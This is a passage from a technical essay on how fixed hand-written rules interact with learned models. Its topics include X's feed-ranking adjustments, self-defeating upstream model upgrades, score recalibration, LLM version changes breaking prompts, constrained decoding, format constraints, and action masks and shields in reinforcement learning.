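JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, another AI-assisted reading of the August code, describes five adjustments that X makes to the weighted sum. If the sum is negative, X replaces it with a tiny positive number. It may lift one post by a little-known author to around 15th place. It multiplies an author's second post by 0.625, the third by 0.4375, and later ones by smaller and smaller factors, down to 0.25. It multiplies posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. Finally, it rearranges the list so that similar posts are spread out.

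The order of these rules matters. Multiplying a score of −4 by 0.75 gives −3, so the penalty for strangers' posts would raise negative scores. X avoids this by making every score positive first. If an engineer removed that step as unnecessary, or moved it to the end, the penalty would raise some of the scores it was meant to lower.

The rule about repeated authors also interacts with the model. X designed the model to score each post independently of the others, which makes the scores consistent and lets X reuse them. But suppose one author has two posts, with scores of 0.20 and 0.19. If X applies the multipliers in order of score, the final scores are 0.20 and about 0.12. If an updated model then raises the second post's score to 0.21, the first post becomes the author's second-best, and its final score falls from 0.20 to 0.125, although its model score has not changed.

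Other rules decide whether X can show a post at all. Some spam filters are set to catch as much spam as possible, even if that means more false alarms, and X applies them only to posts from accounts the user does not follow. By JOPR's count, 26 checks no longer apply once the user follows the author. If a post triggers a false alarm, its author may still get replies from followers while no one else sees the post, and may blame the ranking model.

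The published code may differ from what X runs. Antipov notes that some parameters depend on the user's experimental group, so no single set of values applies to everyone's feed.

### Could a model learn the weights too?

X could instead train one model to predict a post's total value. Each time a user saw a post, the training label would be the sum of the weights of that user's reactions, such as 5.5 for a like and a reply. The average of this label is *w₁p₁* + *w₂p₂* + … + *wₙpₙ*, so a perfect model would give the same scores as the formula. People would still choose the weights, but the weights would be part of the training objective, so changing one would mean retraining the model.

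This would prevent the problem in the holiday-photo example, because there would be no separate reply prediction for a fixed weight to multiply. But it would also make the model harder to train. Suppose 2% of views lead to a like and 0.001% lead to a report. Likes add 0.01 to the average label, and reports subtract only about 0.002. However, because each report lowers the label by 234, reports contribute about 0.55 to the label's variance, compared with 0.005 for likes. The model would have to learn small differences in what people like from labels that vary mostly because of rare, large penalties. Doubling the penalty for reports could make the model worse at predicting everything else.

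The effects of old rules can also persist in the training data. Accounts that Twitter boosted probably gained followers and reactions during the boost, and a model trained on that history may continue to favour them after the rule is gone. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argues that data matters much more than code, since two different algorithms trained on the same data tend to behave alike. Wiedemann similarly considers the new release less transparent than it first appears. Someone reading the code can find a line that boosts subscribers, but not a preference that a transformer has learned.

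### Experiments on whole feeds

The strongest evidence of such rankings' effects is an experiment by Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues, which Nature Asia (2026) summarises. They assigned X users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Those assigned to the algorithmic feed used X more, adopted more conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. The algorithm showed more posts by activists and fewer from traditional news outlets.

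Moving people from the algorithmic feed back to the chronological one had little effect on their views or on whom they followed. One likely reason is that they still followed the accounts they had started following while using the algorithmic feed, so they kept seeing those accounts' posts. An engineer who turned the ranking off to measure its influence could therefore find almost none, even though the ranking had helped determine what people still saw.

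Epstein, Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 randomly selected X users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared each person's For You feed with the feed of accounts they followed. For You was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that agreed with them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). The researchers' explanation is that people often engage with posts because they disagree with them.

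*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) had participants choose the values they wanted their feeds to reflect, and used a language model to rate posts by those values. The resulting order was uncorrelated with the order in the engagement feed. This may overstate the conflict between the chosen values and engagement, because the engagement ranking had already selected these posts, and the remaining differences in their predicted engagement could be small.

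These tests measure the effect of the whole system. A person who switches from a chronological feed to For You gets a different pool of posts, a model, a set of weights and dozens of filters all at once. The results show that the combination has effects, but not how much each part contributes, such as the weight given to replies. To measure the effect of that weight, a platform would have to vary it across random groups of users and keep everything else the same.

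### Authors who write for the weights

Even that experiment would miss a slower effect. When X published its weights, Social Media Today passed on advice about what to post, noting that a copied link was worth 40 times as much as a like. Mick's updates end with lists of what the algorithm "likes" and "doesn't like". If authors follow such advice, they change the posts that the model later learns from. In a small experiment, most authors would not notice that the weight had changed for a few of their readers and would keep writing as before.

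The loop can make a weight wrong while the model stays accurate. Suppose X values a reply in a real conversation at 6.25 points and a reply to bait, such as "Name a film everyone hates", at 0. If 80% of replies belong to real conversations, the average reply is worth 5 points, so X sets the weight at 5. Authors then learn to post bait, and the share of replies in real conversations falls to 40%, which lowers the average value to 2.5. The model still correctly predicts that bait will attract replies, but X continues to count each expected reply as 5 points, which encourages more authors to post bait.

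The fraud models lacked some outcomes because of selective labels. X does record replies, but their meaning has changed. Comparing the predictions with what users did would not reveal this change, because users really did reply.

X has responded with more rules. It changed its payments for replies to discourage groups that reply to one another for money, according to PPC Land. In November 2026 it added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and by December its code looked up those labels when assembling the feed. According to X's description, predicted replies to a labelled post do not count towards that post's ranking. Mick could not confirm that this was in effect yet, because the last switch is not in the public code.

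The new rule depends on a second learned model, Grok, to label bait. A mistaken label would sharply lower a post's score. With a reply weight of 5, the score of the provocative claim in the earlier example would fall from 0.13 to 0.03 if Grok labelled it as reply bait. The loss would be larger for an original post if its author and the user follow each other, since X gives replies to those posts a weight of 20. A sincere question to friends often gets many replies, and a classifier could easily mistake it for bait.

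## An experiment in which a better model made the system worse

When engineers corrected the reply predictions in the feed example, the order of the posts changed because the reply weight stayed the same. If a learned model had combined the predictions instead, the engineers could have retrained it on the corrected ones. But retraining does not always help. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) improved one model in a system that detects cars and pedestrians and retrained the models that used its output, but most of the detection scores fell.

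In a self-defeating improvement, an upstream model improves on its own test, but at least one downstream model does worse on its own test, even after engineers retrain the downstream model with the same method. The tests stay the same throughout.

### Three sources of downstream error

Wu and colleagues start from the downstream model's risk, meaning its expected error on new data. They split the gap between this risk and the lowest achievable risk into three terms:

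excess risk = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

Upstream error is the error that would remain even with the best possible downstream model, because that model has to work from the upstream model's output. An upgrade to the upstream model can increase this error by discarding information the downstream model needs. For example, an image model might get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs alike, which would make its output useless to a downstream model that identifies breeds.

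Approximation error is the extra error that arises because the downstream model has to be of a certain kind, such as a straight line. Estimation error arises because training on limited data does not find the best model of that kind. With some invented figures:

| Downstream error rate | Old upstream model | New upstream model |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible from the original data | 2% | 2% |
| Best possible from the upstream model's output | 5% | 4% |
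| Best possible for a model of the permitted kind | 6% | 8% |
| Achieved by the model that training finds | 8% | 9% |

Each of the three terms is the difference between one row and the next. The upgrade cuts upstream error from 3 points to 2 and estimation error from 2 to 1, but it raises approximation error from 1 to 4, so the downstream model gets worse.

The paper illustrates approximation error with two models. The upstream model predicts a point on a plane for each example, and the downstream classifier uses a straight line to separate the red examples from the green. A new upstream model puts the points closer to their true positions, but a straight line separates those positions badly.

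A simpler version needs only one dimension. Suppose a third of the examples are green and belong at 5, and the rest are red, with half belonging at 1 and half at 9. The old upstream model puts all the red examples at 1, including those that belong at 9, so a single cut at 3 separates the colours perfectly. The new model puts every example where it belongs, and any single cut now misclassifies at least a third of them. A classifier that could make two cuts would separate the colours perfectly again.

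### Errors that had cancelled

A downstream model may also rely on how the errors of two upstream models combine. In this invented example, all three models answer the same yes-or-no question about 100 cases.

| Cases | Correct answer | Model A, old | Model B | Model A, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 25 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 25 | No | No | Yes | No |

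The old model A and model B are each right in only 65 cases, but the downstream model can get all 100 right by answering "yes" whenever they agree. The new model A is right in 75 cases, but the downstream model can no longer distinguish the second and third rows, because A answers "yes" and B answers "no" in both. After retraining, it can get at most 90 cases right, by answering "no" to all 35 in those rows.

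Wu and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a new upstream model that makes no errors. A partial improvement is a safer example, because a downstream model with the same target could copy a perfect model's predictions. In another case, the new model makes the same predictions as the other upstream model, so the downstream model loses the information that the old model added. They suggest that advertising systems are prone to such problems, because models that predict clicks and models that predict purchases have closely related targets.

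### Cars and pedestrians in stereo images

The main experiment used KITTI, a public dataset of driving scenes. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions, and a nearby object shifts more between them than a distant one. This shift is called disparity, and depth equals a constant divided by disparity. In the experiment, a learned model estimated the disparity of every pixel, ordinary code turned the estimates into a cloud of 3D points, and separate learned models detected cars and pedestrians in the cloud.

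The researchers compared two versions of the disparity model with different training losses, the quantities that training minimises. The old version minimised average depth error and the new one minimised average disparity error. If the constant is 400, a point 10 metres away has a disparity of 40, and underestimating that disparity by 1 puts the point at 10.3 metres. A point 40 metres away has a disparity of 10, and the same mistake puts it at 44.4 metres. Training on depth error therefore gives more weight to disparity errors on distant points.

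The test measured disparity error, so the new version won.

| Distance | Disparity error, old model | Disparity error, new model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Up to 20 m | 1.32 | 1.21 |
| 20 to 40 m | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| Over 40 m | 1.12 | 1.20 |

(The paper's caption for these figures swaps the two models, but its text agrees with the figures.) The overall error fell because nearby points dominate the average. If the overall error is a plain average over pixels, about four fifths of the pixels were within 20 metres.

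Wu and colleagues then retrained two kinds of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on the output of each version. They scored the detectors by average precision, both with three-dimensional boxes and from a bird's-eye view. This score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. The test counted pedestrians only if they were within 20 metres.

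| Detector | 3D, old | 3D, new | Bird's-eye, old | Bird's-eye, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 50.34 | 49.30 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 43.79 | 42.77 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 38.51 | 31.47 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 50.49 | 48.29 |

Seven of the eight scores fell. Upstream error probably explains the car results, since most cars were fairly far away, where the new disparity estimates were worse. The pedestrian result is more surprising, because the test covered only the distances at which the estimates had improved. The researchers suspected that the detectors, which had trained on pedestrians at every distance, were now learning from noisier examples of distant ones, so they retrained the detectors without pedestrians beyond 20 metres.

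| 3D score for pedestrians | Old disparity model | New disparity model |
|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN, trained on all distances | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Point-RCNN, trained up to 20 m | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Frustum PointNet, trained on all distances | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Frustum PointNet, trained up to 20 m | 44.10 | 46.14 |

The new disparity model helped both detectors when the training data was limited to 20 metres. This limit is a hand-set cut-off, and it interacted strongly with the learned model. For Point-RCNN, the new disparity model alone lowered the score by 6.8 points and the limit alone lowered it by 3.9, but together they lowered it by only 0.2. For Frustum PointNet, the new disparity model alone gave almost no gain, although it was part of the best combination.

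The car result is less certain than the pedestrian one. The losses were only about one point, and the tables give no margins of error, although the losses appeared with both detectors and on both measures. The result also depends on what counts as a better model. If the researchers had tested the two versions on depth error, which the old version was trained to minimise, the old one might have won, and nobody would have called the change an improvement. The experiment is still realistic, because a team that supplies disparity estimates to others has to choose some test, and disparity error is an obvious choice.

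Better upstream output usually helps. When Wu and colleagues gave the detectors the true disparities, every score rose, and Point-RCNN's 3D score for cars reached 68.06. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to correct the output of each part of the image-captioning system mentioned at the start, without retraining the later parts. Correcting the list of objects raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 69.1%. Correcting the list of activities lowered it from 57.8% to 57.1%, a difference of seven images in 1,000 that could easily be chance. The gains from correcting each of the three components separately add up to 27.5 points, and correcting all three together gained 29.1, so interactions between the corrections had little effect on the overall share.

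### A rule cannot retrain

Wu and colleagues studied learned models, so applying their result to hand-written rules is an inference. A fixed rule can be treated as a downstream model with only one permitted version. It has no estimation error because nothing is estimated, but any gap between the rule and the best use of the upstream output is approximation error, which retraining cannot reduce. A retrained model can learn a new scale of scores, whereas a fixed cut-off like the messaging service's cannot. Fixed rules should therefore fail after upgrades more often than retrained models, though the experiment can't show how much more often. A rule such as "Send the 100 riskiest payments to an analyst" is safer than a fixed cut-off because it depends only on the order of the scores, not their scale.

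Companies that sell scores have run into this problem. *MUSE* (Correia, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) describes how Feedzai updates its fraud models, whose scores dozens of banks and other clients compare with their own thresholds. In one case, adding a third model to a pair caught 1.1 percentage points more fraud at the same rate of false alarms. Without a correction, however, one client would have received about 35% more scores below 0.1 than intended and too few above it, and therefore too few alerts.

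The correction changes the scale of the scores but not their order. Sift's *Models in Disguise* (2017) explains an early version. If the old model scored 1% of orders above 0.9 and the new model scores 1% above 0.7, Sift converts a new score of 0.7 to 0.9, and it converts every other score the same way. Customers then block the same share of orders as before, but more of the blocked orders are fraudulent. Customers might do better still with a new threshold, since a more accurate model may justify blocking more or fewer orders.

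This method needs many scores but no fraud labels. Keeping a 1% alert rate accurate to within a relative error of 10%, with 95% confidence, takes about 38,000 scores, and a 0.1% alert rate takes about 384,000, according to a formula in *MUSE*.

### Upgrades that break prompts and code

Researchers call an update backward compatible if it preserves what users of the old version relied on. One measure is the number of negative flips, which *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines as cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. According to *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021), there can be many negative flips even between two models that differ only in their random starting values. Average accuracy hides these flips if the new model corrects at least as many other cases.

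An update can also remove output that a product needs but the model's developers never counted as correct. *Zeno* (2023) describes a team whose product needed transcripts to include filler words such as "um". Google's speech recogniser stopped detecting them after an update, and the team switched to Amazon's.

With language models, the fixed upstream part is the prompt, and the fixed downstream part is often code that reads the model's answer. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) upgraded the model while keeping two prompting methods unchanged. The model graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3. The table shows how often its grade exactly matched a person's on the 2019 test collection.

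| Prompting method | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA (one direct prompt) | 55.80% | 35.63% |
| EXAM (a list of questions about each passage) | 38.95% | 45.06% |

The upgrade lowered UMBRELA's score by 20 points and raised the other method's by 6, an interaction of 26 points. A company that had chosen UMBRELA because it worked better with GPT-4o mini would have ended up with the worse method. Under UMBRELA, 28.0% of all judgments in the combined 2019 and 2020 data went from right to wrong, which is nearly half of those GPT-4o mini had got right. But the correlation with human grades fell only from 0.609 to 0.557, so GPT-5 mini may have ordered the passages nearly as well as GPT-4o mini did and used the grades differently. That would make this partly another problem of scale.

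The damage was smaller in a commercial product. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prompts in Tursio, a tool for searching company databases, passed every test with GPT-4-32k, 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. Some tests failed because GPT-4.5-preview added remarks or used formats that Tursio's code could not read. Rewritten prompts passed every test with GPT-4.1. Both perfect scores are partly due to the method, because the engineers had adjusted each set of prompts until the tests passed.

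Many of Tursio's prompts had depended on unstated requirements, such as sorting the results when a user asked about a trend "over time". GPT-4.1 followed explicit instructions more closely but was worse at inferring these requirements. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found a similar pattern in updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3. Losses of more than 20% were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt did not state as for those it did.

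Code written to compensate for a weak model can hold back a stronger one. One developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said such mechanisms had "turned into shackles". *MuninAI* (2026) cites results from the AstaBench benchmark in which a newer model modestly improved a general-purpose agent but made several specialised agents worse.

These are exceptions to a strong upward trend. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that one coding agent's score on a software benchmark rose from 49.0% to 73.2% when its developers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 without changing the surrounding software. The two findings are compatible because a simple agent relies on fewer assumptions about its model than a specialised one. They also suggest that a company should test an upgrade in its own product, since benchmarks and other people's agents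 don't contain the company's rules.

Keeping the old model for difficult cases does not always help. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried sending the 10% of requests most at risk of a negative flip back to the old model. Of the three updates they discuss in detail, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, or about three of 164 programming problems. No single warning sign worked for every task and update. The old model may also become unavailable. OpenAI gave Tursio's developers a year's notice before shutting down GPT-4-32k, but only three months for GPT-4.5-preview.

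### Training the parts together

Engineers could instead train the whole system jointly. They would calculate how a small change in the upstream model affects the downstream error, then adjust both models to reduce that error. In the stereo experiment, this would train the disparity model to be accurate at the distances that matter for detecting cars. Engineers would also no longer judge the disparity model by a test that ignores what the detectors need. Wu and colleagues discuss joint training but did not test it, and they warn that downstream tasks may conflict. For example, the car detector might need accurate estimates at 50 metres, and the pedestrian detector at 10.

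There are practical obstacles too. An outside company may own one of the models, or the training data may be stored in different data centres. A team may retrain a personalisation model every few hours but could not afford to retrain a large language model that often. An upstream model may also have thousands of downstream users, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give each user's errors.

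A hand-written threshold makes the model mathematically harder to train. If the cut-off is 0.9, raising a score from 0.70 to 0.71 doesn't change the result, so the training calculation doesn't indicate which way to adjust the score. Engineers can replace the cut-off with a smooth curve during training and restore it afterwards. Changing the cut-off later could then mean retraining the model, as with ranking weights built into a feed model's training.

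## Rules that forbid some of a model's outputs: format constraints and action masks

Some hand-written rules take away options from a model while it is choosing an output, unlike a threshold, which acts on a score the model has already produced. Companies use these rules to make language models write text that other software can read. Researchers use them to keep game-playing agents and robots from making illegal or dangerous moves.

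A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and ordinary code picks one. (A bug in such code at Anthropic in 2025 sometimes dropped the most likely token.) In constrained decoding, the code first sets the probability to zero for every token that would make a valid output impossible, then rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to 1. A grammar usually defines what is valid, such as the syntax of JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. This kind of mask prevents the model from writing an invalid answer, provided that it reaches the end of the answer, whereas a word filter on finished text can only reject a bad one.

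### An invented delivery date

Suppose a program reads suppliers' emails and records delivery dates. Its format allows either a date, such as "1 March", or the word "unknown". One email promises delivery in "1 to 2 weeks". The model starts its answer with "1" with probability 0.9 and with "unknown" with probability 0.1. After "1", it nearly always continues with "to 2 weeks" and produces a date only 1% of the time. After "unknown", it always produces a valid answer.

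The mask permits A because a valid date can start with "1". It then blocks "to", so the model has to finish with a date. The program therefore records an invented date nine times out of ten.

If the program instead let the model answer freely and threw away every invalid answer, it would get the model's own distribution given that the answer is valid. A valid answer starting with A has probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and one starting with B has probability 0.1, so:

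P(A given a valid answer) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1) = 0.009 / 0.109 ≈ 8%

| | A ("1 …") | B ("unknown") |
|---|---|---|
| Model's first choice | 90% | 10% |
| Continuations that are valid | 1% | 100% |
| Result of step-by-step masking | 90% | 10% |
| Model's distribution given a valid answer | 8% | 92% |

Discarding invalid answers and sampling again would take about nine attempts for each valid answer in this example, and far more for a long output in a strict format. Masking needs only one attempt, but a test that checked only the format would pass every invented date.

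### Correcting the distortion

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, give the general formula. The correct probability of the next token is proportional to:

P(token, given the text so far) × *c*(text so far plus that token)

Here *c* is the "expected future grammaticality", the probability that the model would produce a valid output if it continued freely from that point. It is 0.01 for A and 1 for B. Ordinary masking sets *c* to 1 whenever any valid ending exists, however unlikely, and to 0 otherwise.

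If *c* is the same for every permitted token, masking causes no distortion. The amount of distortion therefore depends on the model and the prompt. If a clearer prompt raised the share of valid continuations after A from 1% to 90%, the correct probability of A would be 0.81/0.91, or 89%, almost the same as with masking.

Park and colleagues showed the distortion with the model Mixtral-8x7B. When they prompted it for a string of 0s and 1s ending in 1, its output ended in 1 about 90% of the time. When they imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1, that share fell to 30%. The model generated 0 as the first digit about half the time, and the grammar then allowed only 00000.

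Computing *c* exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is impractical. Park and colleagues propose a correction, ASAp, that starts with the mask's estimate of 1 and lowers it as it generates samples. In the delivery example, if one attempt started with A, the mask would remove 99% of the probability at the next step. ASAp would then lower its estimate for A to 0.01, and the next attempt would choose A 8% of the time.

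ASAp's correction takes much longer with real grammars. After 2,000 samples per problem, the distribution had barely moved closer to the correct one on some problems. The effect on correct answers was mixed. On one programming problem, 1,588 of ASAp's samples were correct, compared with 12 under plain masking, but on another ASAp produced only 69 correct samples and masking produced 363. Even a perfect correction only recovers the model's own distribution over the allowed outputs, which may favor wrong answers.

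A faster method is to predict *c*. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar to estimate, from the current position in the grammar, how likely the language model is to finish validly. Measured by KL divergence, this brought the output four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking did. It took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, whereas ASAp took up to 20 times as long. However, the small model is fitted to one language model's outputs, so a team that upgrades the language model has to retrain it.

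### Does a required format make models reason worse?

The best-known evidence that format constraints can make a model less accurate comes from *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024). On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5% in ordinary text and 23.4% when the prompt required particular JSON fields, although the second figure varied greatly with the prompt's wording. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 76.0% to 49.3%. Both models stayed within two points of their ordinary scores when the prompt asked for JSON without naming the fields. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before it had reasoned. Format constraints lowered accuracy less on classification tasks and sometimes raised it.

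Kurt, who works for .txt, a company that sells constrained-decoding software, objected in *Say What You Mean* that the comparison was unfair. One prompt told the model to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON or naming any tool, and the researchers extracted answers with a second language model, which made its own mistakes. Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and constrained output did slightly better on all of them: 78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%.

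*Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (Castillo, 2024) confirmed that result for Llama but not for GPT-4o mini. On a task that involves tracking objects as people swap them, GPT-4o mini scored 95.1% in free text and 89.8% with an enforced JSON format. With three worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 92.7% and 65.9%. Bad prompts explained much but not all of the original finding.

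These early tests often changed the prompt and the mask together. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured their effects separately on competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. For six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points. Enforcing the format with a mask lowered it by about 1.6 points more. This smaller drop fits the formula, since a mask has little to remove when the model is already following the prompt's format. Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average when asked for a format.

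One of those three then failed badly under a mask. The table shows accuracy on the maths problems when the prompt asked for XML, another data format.

| | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5.4 nano |
|---|---|---|
| XML requested | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| XML requested and enforced by a mask | 86.7% | 29.5% |

The mask did not lower the older model's score, and the upgrade made no difference without the mask, but the mask and the upgrade together lowered the score by about 57 points. Under the mask, GPT-5.4 nano wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of the answer. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the model for enforced JSON and that this training did not carry over to other grammars. The model's maths score with enforced JSON was slightly above its free-text score, so a team that tested only JSON would have missed the problem.

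Claude Haiku 4.5 did well in that study but worse in *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), which gave it harder maths problems and a long JSON template with fields for the known values, the approach and a check of each step. With the template, its accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because it reached the limit on answer length before finishing. That limit is also set by hand, so much of the loss came from the template and the limit acting together. The model scored 80.7% when asked for the same content in prose. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points, and the drop persisted when the length limit was quadrupled, so that loss had a different cause.

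Stronger models lost less accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% either way. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on problems from a harder competition, but that is a net loss of only seven correct answers out of 133, which is weak evidence of a real effect. Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The studies suggest that formats often do little harm to capable models, but that particular combinations of model, format and limit can do a lot of harm.

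The usual remedy is to let the model reason before the format applies. When Lee and colleagues had the open-weight models answer freely and then rewrite the answer in the format, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in two. This requires a second call to the model. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) avoid the second call by switching the mask on only after the model writes a trigger token.

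### When the mask removes answers

JSON syntax restricts the format of a model's answer, but a mask can also restrict which answers the model can give. Many AI agents have a component that reads a request and chooses which tool to use, if any, such as a weather service. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) tested three small Qwen3 models on this task in English and Korean, with a mask that allowed only ten tool names and "None".

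Masked answers were more accurate than free answers when a request needed a tool. But when no tool fitted, the models became significantly worse at answering "None" in four of the six combinations of model and language, by as much as 29.5 points. This happened even though the mask always allowed "None".

In Korean, limiting the answer to one line lowered the smallest model's accuracy on these requests by 20.0 points, and adding the mask then raised it by 19.5. An engineer who switched both on at once would have seen a drop of only 0.5 points and concluded that neither mattered. The mask helped mostly by making answers readable. Of the 698 correct refusals it restored across all the tests, 545 had previously contained no readable answer.

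A mask can also block an action by accident. According to Lee, Li and colleagues found that a JSON constraint stopped some models from using tools at all, because those models start a tool call with a bracket that the constraint didn't allow.

The software that receives the output may not detect any of this. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) reports that, in tests of small models, enforcing the format raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. An engineer who monitored only parsing errors would see them disappear and miss the drop in correct answers.

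### Training an agent under a mask

The masks described so far act on models that others had already trained. In reinforcement learning, a mask can also affect training. An agent's policy is the model that gives each action a probability. The agent tries actions and receives rewards, and each update to the policy makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. In a complicated game, most actions are invalid at any moment, so programmers often mask them.

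*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) shows how masking changes the policy gradient update. Suppose a policy gives four actions equal scores, and the agent picks the first and receives a reward of 1. The update raises the first action's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers each other action's score in proportion to that action's own probability.

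| | Action 1 (chosen) | Action 2 | Action 3 (invalid) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without a mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Change in score without a mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability with a mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Change in score with a mask | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

With the mask, the training update does not change the invalid action's score. Huang and Ontañón prove that this is the correct update for the policy and mask combined. Training therefore improves the combination but does not directly train the policy to identify invalid actions.

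The experiments used a simple strategy game in which an agent gathers resources on maps of four sizes. Gathering everything nearby earned 40 points. The experiments compared action masking with penalties for invalid actions and with "naive" masking, which blocks invalid actions but computes the update as if no mask existed. They also tested agents trained with the mask after removing it.

| Map | Penalty (best of four settings) | Mask | Naive mask | Mask removed after training |
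|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 17.4 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map. On the largest, an agent choosing at random would pick a unit it could command about once in 300 tries, so it almost never reached a reward to learn from. An agent trained with naive masking scored well, and on the smallest map it crossed to the other side for extra resources. But its policy changed erratically between updates, and on the largest map it took 49% of the training time to reach 40 points, compared with 18% for an agent trained with proper masking.

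The last column shows how much the trained policies depended on the mask. On the largest map, removing it after training cut the score from 40 to 17, and the agent selected an invalid unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. The effect of such an ablation depends on when the mask is removed, since an agent trained without it on the same map scored close to zero.

### Why policies come to depend on a mask

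*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains both results. For example, suppose an agent is in a long corridor with a staircase at the end. Without a mask, it tries "descend" in the corridor, where the action is useless, and each update lowers that action's score. The policy uses much the same internal features in both places, so "descend" also becomes less likely at the staircase before the agent has ever been there. Under the paper's assumptions, its probability there is at most *e*^(−*K*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of actions and *K* grows with each update. With 10 actions and *K* = 5, it falls from 10% to below 0.07%.

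A mask prevents this, but it also means the policy never has to learn to tell a corridor from a staircase. Zabounidis and colleagues found that their agents' performance collapsed when the mask used in training was removed, a worse result than Huang and Ontañón's. They therefore trained the same network to also predict which actions were valid. Replacing the true mask with these predictions lowered the score only from 43.9 to 43.2. This helps if the environment's rules are available during training but not after deployment, as may happen when a robot leaves its simulator.

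Language models can now train under a mask too. In *GrammarRL* (2026), the model generates answers with the grammar enforced, and training rewards good complete answers. This should teach the model to avoid openings like A that lead to bad valid answers. The training might also make the model depend on the grammar, though the method penalizes moving too far from the original model, which should limit that dependence.

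### Shields and their guarantees

An invalid action usually does nothing, but a dangerous one can wreck a robot. A shield is a rule that lists the permitted actions in each situation and replaces any other action the policy chooses with a permitted one.

That substitution creates a problem in training. Suppose a robot at a ledge chooses to move forward, but the shield makes it stop, so it doesn't fall. If the update credits that good outcome to "forward", the policy learns that moving forward at a ledge is fine. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore advises training the critic, which estimates how good actions are, on the action the robot carried out. This avoids the false lesson, but the policy still never learns that moving forward is dangerous.

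*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a shield helps by letting an agent learn its task without also having to learn, by trial and error, to avoid hazards. In the same experiments, an agent without a shield earned a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training. When safety and reward conflict, *RECREG* (2026) replaces the policy's unsafe actions and also builds safety into the policy's update.

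Unlike the thresholds in earlier cases, a shield can guarantee safety regardless of the learned policy. If the system starts in a safe state, and every permitted action in a safe state leads to another safe state, the system stays in safe states whatever the policy chooses. The guarantee would still hold after a policy upgrade, though the new policy could get less done under the same shield.

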